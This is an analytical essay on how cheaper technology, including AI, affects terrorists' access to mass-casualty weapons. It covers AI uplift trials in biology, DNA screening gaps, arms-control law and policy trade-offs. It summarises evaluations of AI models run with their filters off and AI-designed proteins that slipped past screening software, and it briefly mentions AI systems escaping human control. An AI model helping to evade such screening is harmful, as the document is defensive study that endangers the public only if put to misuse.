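A developer pays to train a model once, before anyone uses it, whereas users pay each time they run it. Developers can train a small model for longer, or on a larger model's answers, so that it performs nearly as well as the larger model and costs much less to run. Users then pay less, although the developer may have spent more on training. Prices also depend on competition and profit margins. A low price per question therefore doesn't mean that a newcomer could train the same model cheaply.

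A developer that withholds a model's weights forces outsiders who can't steal or buy the model to train an equivalent. Training is expensive, though its cost falls by a factor of perhaps six to eight each year. Once somebody publishes an equivalent model, outsiders pay only to run it, and that cost is already low and falling faster than the cost of training. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a home computer's graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models.

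### When attackers and defenders both do more

Cheaper technology lets defenders do more as well. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019) models what happens when both sides increase their efforts together. In its simple models of invasions and of attacks on software, extra effort favours attackers at first and defenders later. When both armies are small, the defender can't cover a long border, and a few more troops on each side help the attacker find a gap. Once both armies are large, the defender can cover the whole border.

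Software flaws can illustrate the same pattern. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them independently, each finding any given flaw with probability *p*. Defenders repair every flaw they find, so attackers can use only the flaws that they found and defenders missed, which number 1,000 × *p* × (1 − *p*) on average.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws that only attackers have found |
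|---|---|
| 10% | 90 |
| 50% | 250 |
| 90% | 90 |
| 99% | 10 |

If AI tools raised both sides from 10 to 50 per cent, the program would become much less safe. If they raised both to 99 per cent, it would be safer than it was at the start. The transition could still be long and harmful, and ten remaining flaws may be enough for a determined attacker.

The result also assumes that defenders keep pace with attackers. If attackers find 90 per cent of the flaws and defenders find 30 per cent, attackers have 630 left to exploit. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* makes this criticism of the theory, which depends on companies investing in defence. Hospitals and small firms with old systems often fail to do so.

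Defenders can handle an increase in the number of attacks more easily than an increase in their speed. If a network has several independent layers of defence that each stop nine attacks in ten, adding one layer keeps the expected number of breaches the same when attacks increase tenfold. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models layered defences in more detail and finds that small changes in how quickly defenders detect an intruder, relative to how quickly the intruder gets through, matter as much as enormous changes in the number of attacks. Defenders can partly control these speeds by slowing data transfers or requiring a person to approve risky actions. Cheap AI agents would therefore do more damage by speeding up each attack than by increasing the number of attacks, at least where the layers are independent.

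Biology may not follow the same pattern, since vaccines take much longer to deliver than software fixes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that biology currently favours attackers and that AI may increase their advantage. Such judgements depend partly on what "offence-defence balance" means. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that writers use the term for costs, the amount of damage and the incentive to attack first. It suggests that finding ways to help defenders matters more than deciding which side is ahead.

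### Trials of novices with and without AI

Researchers can directly measure uplift, which is how much better an untrained person does with an AI model than without it. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. That result did not establish whether a beginner with the model could do the work.

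*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far, which ran from June to August 2025. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet without AI (76 people) or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off (77 people). Participants had eight weeks and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructors. Their tasks stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, with materials safe for beginners. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

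Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). At growing cells, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55 per cent of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also got further through almost every procedure. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

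So few people finished that, if AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36 per cent of the time. The result rules out a very large benefit from those models in those conditions, but not a moderate one. The conditions also made the work easier for both groups than it would be for a real attacker, who would have to find a laboratory and materials and join the separate steps together.

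Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from the biosecurity group SecureBio and from RAND, later read the participants' conversations with the models for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026). In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. The original study had recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right pieces, of whom 12 completed the task. The laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for 12 out of 56, so bad advice from the models accounted for some of the failures that had looked like poor lab technique.

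Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The researchers think a new trial might find more uplift. That seems likely, and the 2025 result should not reassure anyone about current models. METR notes that careful trials often do not fit companies' release schedules. The 2025 trial finished in August and came out the following February, and by December 2026 the models in it were more than a year old.

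A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory used an even older model, ChatGPT o1. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees without laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. After two attempts, four of the five people with AI had succeeded, as had three of the five without it. Ten people are far too few to establish a difference, and experts helped anyone who got stuck. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT that could use video repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that their equipment didn't have.

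AI has helped novices much more with work on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than novices using them. AISI found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable procedure for recovering a virus. It also reports that novices have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help, but gives no success rates. AISI says those who used the model more did better, while Hong and colleagues found no such link between use and success.

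The gap between written plans and laboratory results supports the argument that tacit knowledge protects the public. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn against relying on this protection because the simplest kinds of biological attack need only basic laboratory skills. The 2025 trial gives them some support, since five beginners completed its central tasks in eight weeks without AI, although the tasks were simplified.

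Trials by developers are harder to interpret. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an Anthropic trial from 2024 that found no significant uplift and a later one in which Claude Opus 4 raised scores 2.53-fold. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which the company Reflection compared how well its new model and Kimi K3 helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Reflection concluded that neither offered material uplift. But the sample was small and included one extreme result, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, so a trial like this can hardly show that there is no uplift.

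### Relative gain, absolute gain and harm

AISI's figure is a ratio of odds, so the absolute change it implies depends on the starting point. If 10 per cent of people would write a workable procedure without AI, multiplying the odds by 4.7 raises that to about 34 per cent. If only one person in 1,000 would, the same multiple raises that to about five in 1,000, which is nearly a fivefold increase but an absolute gain of less than half a percentage point.

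Kempkey and colleagues estimate the expected harm from terrorism by multiplying the number of attempts, the share that succeed and the severity of a successful attack. They think AI is likely to raise the first two by helping with planning, while practical obstacles continue to limit severity.

The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database lists more than 200,000 attacks since 1970. Only a few hundred involved chemical, biological or radioactive material, most of them chemical, and none involved a nuclear explosion. The university's POICN database also covers plots and failed attempts. Most incidents in such records hurt few people, and a handful, above all Aum Shinrikyo's, account for a large share of the injuries. In one of the largest biological attacks, a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella in 1984, making 751 people ill but killing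 no one. The commune had its own medical laboratory, so it was not a group of untrained amateurs.

The databases rely heavily on press and court reports and miss plots that nobody discovered. They also cover a period when attackers had little or no help from AI. They are a useful starting point for estimates, but they cannot show how fast the risk is changing.

The following numbers are invented. They show how the three measures can give conflicting results when a new tool helps both untrained individuals and trained groups.

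| | Untrained individuals | Trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 5 |
| Chance of success before and after | 0.1%, then 0.5% | 20%, then 40% |
| Relative gain | fivefold | twofold |
| Absolute gain | 0.4 percentage points | 20 percentage points |
| Extra successful attacks | 4 | 1 |
| Deaths in each successful attack | 10 | 1,000 |
| Extra deaths | 40 | 1,000 |

The individuals gain most in relative terms and carry out more of the extra attacks, but the trained groups cause most of the extra deaths. If the tool also made the individuals' attacks as deadly as the groups', the individuals would cause 4,990 extra deaths, more than the groups. Cronin's argument fits the first five rows for individuals, and Horowitz's concern with organisation fits the column for groups.

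Forecasters seem to expect harm to rise more slowly than uplift. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. This would follow, for example, if novices accounted for a quarter of the original risk and nobody else gained any uplift.

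People with training may gain more in absolute terms than novices, because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. The laboratory trials described above tested only novices. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five worrying cases of biological research with Claude, and *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) notes that the users in all five were scientists. Companies will find scientists harder to screen than beginners, because most scientists who ask similar questions have legitimate reasons.

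## Arms control that takes non-state actors into account

Governments wrote most arms control treaties to restrain one another, and terrorist groups cannot join these treaties. Geneva Call's pledge against mines is unusual in being open to armed groups. Over the past few decades, governments have also agreed on what they must keep from others through criminal laws, guarded stocks, export licences and customer checks. These rules bind the people terrorists depend on.

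### Resolution 1540

In February 2004 Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, confessed on television to passing nuclear technology to other countries. His network had supplied the governments of Libya, Iran and North Korea. A Malaysian factory made centrifuge parts for the network to send to Libya, and Malaysia had no comprehensive export control law until 2010. Many of the sellers were private businessmen who might have sold to anyone able to pay.

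In April 2004 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 (*S/RES/1540 (2004)*) under the part of the UN Charter that lets it bind every member state, including those that have never joined the weapons treaties. The resolution forbids states to give any support to non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" against anyone who tries to make, acquire or use such weapons. Finally, they must keep account of dangerous materials, guard them, police their borders and license exports.

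By November 2025, 185 of the UN's 193 members had reported on their measures, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025). The reports include measures that states only plan to take, so the high number does not prove that the controls work. Only 39 states had submitted action plans. In Southeast Asia, six of ASEAN's eleven members had export control laws by March 2026, almost 22 years after Resolution 1540 required them, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs newsletter *1540er Issue #4* (2026).

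The committee that oversees the resolution has no inspectors and cannot punish anyone. Its experts visit a state only by invitation, and they visited four in the year to November 2025 to help with action plans. In March 2026 the committee had no chair and only six of its nine experts, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). Russia wants the committee to direct the experts strictly, while the United States complains that one member's opposition has kept the experts away from regional meetings. The committee must review progress worldwide by December 2027.

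Nobody can count the attacks that Resolution 1540 has prevented. Its value depends on thousands of decisions by customs officers and companies. DHL, for example, told UN officials that it checks shipments, customers and suppliers against sanctions lists. Such checks can catch a known smuggler, but they will miss a new group that buys through an unlisted front company.

### National laws under the weapons treaties

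The biological and chemical weapons treaties already required national laws of this kind. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention obliges each member to prohibit and prevent the making or keeping of biological weapons on its territory. CBW Events describes a treaty without such measures as "essentially just a declaration of intent".

By July 2025, 166 of the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had reported having laws to carry it out, two more than a year earlier, according to OPCW (2025). Only 130 had laws covering all the basic requirements. Members need further measures, such as chemical security rules and oversight of research that others could misuse.

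These laws let the police act before an attack. Japan had none when Aum Shinrikyo was making sarin. Germany had one against biological weapons in 2018, when police in Cologne arrested a man who had bought more than 3,000 castor beans online and extracted the poison ricin from some of them. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison, although he had not yet attacked anyone. Finding him also took intelligence work, since the case reportedly began when a foreign intelligence service noticed his purchases.

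Prosecutors can also apply such laws too broadly. In the United States, they charged a woman under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention after she smeared chemicals on a rival's door handle, causing a minor burn. The Supreme Court overturned her conviction in 2014.

### Export controls and DNA orders

Export-control groups are informal associations of supplier countries. The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The Australia Group began in 1985, after Iraq used poison gas against Iran. Iraq had bought many of the ingredients legally from Western companies.

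Members of the Australia Group share lists of chemicals, germs and equipment that need an export licence. When one member refuses a sale, it tells the others so that the buyer cannot just turn to another member. Since 2002 the group has also expected exporters to seek a licence for unlisted goods if they have reason to suspect the goods are meant for weapons, and it has named terrorists as well as states among the buyers it wants to stop. But members decide by consensus and enforce those decisions through their own laws, and China, a very large chemical producer, is not a member.

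Export controls work best against buyers who need something rare from abroad, and states are more often in that position than terrorist groups. Aum Shinrikyo bought many of its chemicals inside Japan through front companies, so the sellers did not need export licences. Checks on domestic customers would have been more useful.

In DNA screening, a supplier compares each order, domestic or foreign, with the genomes of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. Many of the largest suppliers have done this voluntarily since 2009. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it can undercut the others. Hopkins (2026) reports in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that the industry supports compulsory rules, and this disadvantage may be one reason.

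Tests of screening have given mixed results. Almost every supplier failed the test in the MIT study, in which researchers disguised their orders for influenza sequences in simple ways. The study therefore measured how suppliers handle buyers who try to deceive them, which is the case that matters for security.

In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft used AI to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 dangerous proteins on a computer, then ran them through four screening programs. Some of the programs missed many variants. After updates, they caught on average about 97 per cent of the variants most likely to work. The result is encouraging because the developers fixed the fault before anyone is known to have exploited it. However, the test covered only one generation of design tools, and the software does not help if a supplier doesn't use it.

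On 5 November 2026 the United States adopted rules requiring researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that check customers and orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which summarises a report in *Science*. Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist, welcomed the policy but criticised it for not covering buyers without federal money and for exempting sequences shorter than 50 base pairs (the units of DNA). Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy leaves older benchtop machines in use and does nothing about ways of altering a pathogen that need no synthetic DNA.

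The exemption for private buyers is the most serious gap, since a terrorist is unlikely to hold a federal grant. Suppliers may apply the same checks to everyone for convenience, but they don't have to. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could close this gap with existing legal text. Hopkins expects American rules to influence foreign suppliers because they want to sell in the American market. That influence will be weakest on suppliers with no American customers.

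The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) also want to keep attackers from learning which suppliers might let an order through. An attacker who doesn't know this may have to try several. If each supplier has an independent 90 per cent chance of stopping a dangerous order, someone who tries ten has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.9¹⁰), but would also expect nine refusals. Screening therefore protects people much better if suppliers report refused orders to each other and to the police.

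### Keeping the defence and giving up the weapon

Controls on customers can fail, so governments also need defences. The simplest strategy is to give up a weapon but continue research on defences against it, as the Biological Weapons Convention allows. The usual worry is that a state will use this exemption to hide a weapons programme, as the Soviet Union hid its own behind a civilian drug enterprise.

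More openness from governments could help, but they have been slow to provide it. In 1991 members of the Convention agreed to declare their biodefence programmes. The Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* calls these declarations largely unsuccessful because the vast majority of members have consistently failed to make them. The chemical treaty is easier to police because it sets a limit in tonnes for the most dangerous agents, and inspectors visit the laboratories that make more than very small amounts. A weight limit would do little to restrict germs, since a laboratory can grow a large quantity from one vial.

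The talks on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention may not change this soon. According to CBW Events, by August 2026 delegates had agreed, or nearly agreed, on 93.5 per cent of their draft text, but they were still working out what later discussions of verification should cover. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the conference that began the process, warned that the whole process might collapse without agreement in December.

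Terrorists are more likely to benefit from poor security in a legitimate defensive laboratory than from a secret weapons programme. In 2009, after the FBI had blamed Bruce Ivins for the anthrax letters, the army counted the stocks at his institute and found more than 9,000 vials that were not in its database. Inspectors looking for weapons production might not notice a missing vial. Regular stock counts, staff vetting and a rule that nobody works alone with the most dangerous agents would help more than such inspections, and they do not depend on a treaty.

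### Developing defences first

In 2002 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, proposed a broader strategy called "differential technological development". Governments and funders would slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues added that funders could also favour safer substitutes for a risky technology. Unlike Joy's relinquishment, the strategy does not require anyone to give up a technology permanently. It can reduce harm even if every technology is eventually invented, because protective technologies can arrive before the dangerous ones.

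Suppose that a new weapon will become available to small groups in ten years and a good defence in fifteen, with a 4 per cent chance of a disastrous attack in each year between. The chance of at least one attack in the five-year gap is about 18 per cent. If researchers complete the defence three years sooner, the gap shrinks to two years and the chance falls to about 8 per cent. Delaying the weapon by three years has the same effect, but it needs the cooperation of everyone who might develop the weapon, while a single government can pay for the defence.

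It is hard to know which technologies are defensive. Supporters of the American virus-hunting programme DEEP VZN saw it as preparation for pandemics, while Esvelt thought it would give terrorists a list of weapons. A tool that finds software flaws can be used for attack or defence, depending on who has it. Officials will also be tempted to call whatever they already fund defensive. The strategy is most convincing for things with little use in an attack, such as the masks, cleaner air and sewage monitoring that Esvelt recommends. These also help against natural disease, so the money is not wasted even if no attack comes.

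### Keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed that governments should keep dangerous AI from terrorists much as they keep fissile material from them. Governments would track advanced chips to keep them from the wrong people. Companies would guard the weights of models that could help someone cause mass casualties, and developers would build safeguards into their models so that ordinary users could not get such help.

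Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy and a former board member of OpenAI, accepts the danger but rejects the plan as a permanent solution. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that a government can influence the most advanced models by concentrating on a few enormous computing centres. Denying terrorists a fixed capability, such as help with making smallpox, is harder because the access effect soon makes that capability cheap to reproduce.

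Toner illustrates this by imagining that a bomb needed less and less uranium each year. At first governments could guard enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more intrusive and less effective. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that even with a physical choke point, nuclear non-proliferation has taken decades of diplomacy, continuous inspection and sometimes military confrontation.

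Toner would treat the delay before a capability spreads as an adaptation buffer, a time to prepare. Companies that run power and water systems could rebuild their computer security, and governments could stockpile masks, improve disease monitoring and invest in vaccines that work against many strains. She also supports better forecasts of what models will soon be able to do, and measures that lengthen the delay, such as keeping the newest models private for a while. Her proposal resembles the defender-first window, but many of the preparations need no access to the model. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had made a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), noting that limits on the spread of AI also obstruct its beneficial uses.

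The evidence since then supports Toner's criticism of the plan, but it also weakens her alternative. Open-weight models now catch up with the best public ones within months. No government can deny a capability to terrorists for long if a company in another country publishes it that soon. But few water companies can rebuild their systems in six months, and a new vaccine usually takes years. Toner admits that the buffer may be too short and does not think adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

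Restricting access is suited to AI assistance with pathogens and preparation is suited to software security, so the two strategies conflict less than they seem to. Even a temporary restriction would need Chinese cooperation, since Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese members of an unofficial dialogue, explores whether the two governments could coordinate against misuse. The governments share an interest in doing so, because terrorists could use a model released in one country to attack the other.

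### If mass destruction became easy

Bostrom considered a much worse case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one day people may draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. One of his examples is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from common materials. States would have no choke point to guard or stockpile to destroy, and they could not undo the discovery.

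In such a world ordinary policing would not be enough. If one person in a million would use the weapon, there would be 8,000 attackers among eight billion people, and a police force that stopped 99.9 per cent of them would still miss eight. Bostrom therefore argued that civilisation could survive only with extremely effective preventive policing and a world government strong enough to ensure that no country became a refuge for attackers. He sketched a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings, and officials intervene when it detects something suspicious. He did not recommend building it now, and he acknowledged that it could be used for oppression.

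The most obvious objection to this surveillance is that it would end private life for billions of people to stop a few thousand. Officials would also investigate innocent people, 800,000 of them a year if the software wrongly flagged one person in 10,000. Journalists, opposition parties and people with unpopular beliefs could not meet unobserved, even if the officials never abused their powers.

Governments would probably abuse the power to watch everyone. In the twentieth century they killed far more people than terrorists did, many of them their own citizens. A government with this power could find and stop anyone trying to remove it, so a bad regime might last indefinitely. The system would also give its own staff enormous power, and the Ivins case is a reminder that insiders can be the threat. Bostrom's supporters can answer that even a harsh government would be better than the end of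 civilisation. They are right if those are the only two options, but a government could claim they were long before that was true.

No weapon so far, including biological weapons and cheap drones, has come close to Bostrom's example. The hypothesis is a good reason to avoid inventing such a weapon and to develop defences early, but not to give governments these powers while they can still monitor a few dangerous materials instead of everyone.

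### Choosing a policy by the route

The best policy depends on how a group would get the weapon. Imagine a portable device that can disable a power station from a distance. Some armies stock it, and only four companies make one of its essential parts. A government can afford one of three policies. It can persuade the armies to destroy their stocks, which ends theft. It can have the four companies check their customers, which stops two-thirds of attempts to build the device with their part. Or it can protect power stations, which halves the damage from any attack.

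The figures in the table are invented, and an attack on an unprotected station counts as 100 units of harm. In the first row, the chance over ten years that a group attacks is 6 per cent with a stolen device, 3 per cent with one it builds using the special part, and 1 per cent with one it builds from ordinary parts, so the expected harm is 10 units. In the second row the chances are 1, 9 and 0 per cent, and in the third they are 1, 0 and 29 per cent.

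| Main route | No policy | Destroy stocks | Check customers | Protect power stations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft from armies | 10 | **4** | 8 | 5 |
| Building with the special part | 10 | 9 | **4** | 5 |
| Building from ordinary parts | 30 | 29 | 30 | **15** |

Each policy is best in one row. Protecting power stations is never the worst, so it is a sensible choice for a government that does not know which route a group will take. The calculation assumes that the policies cost the same and that a group blocked on one route does not try another. If thieves who found the depots empty turned to the four companies, the government would need to check customers as well.

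The table leaves out two cases. If a sponsor gives the device to a proxy, customer checks do not stop the transfer, and the sponsor will not destroy its own stock. Other governments would then have to rely on sanctions, interception of shipments or the threat of retaliation. If nobody has invented the device yet, fine-grained relinquishment may be better than all three policies, provided the few laboratories able to develop it agree.

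A technology can also move down the table as it gets cheaper. A government that begins by securing depots may later have to check customers. It should start protecting power stations before ordinary parts are good enough for weapons, because that work takes years.
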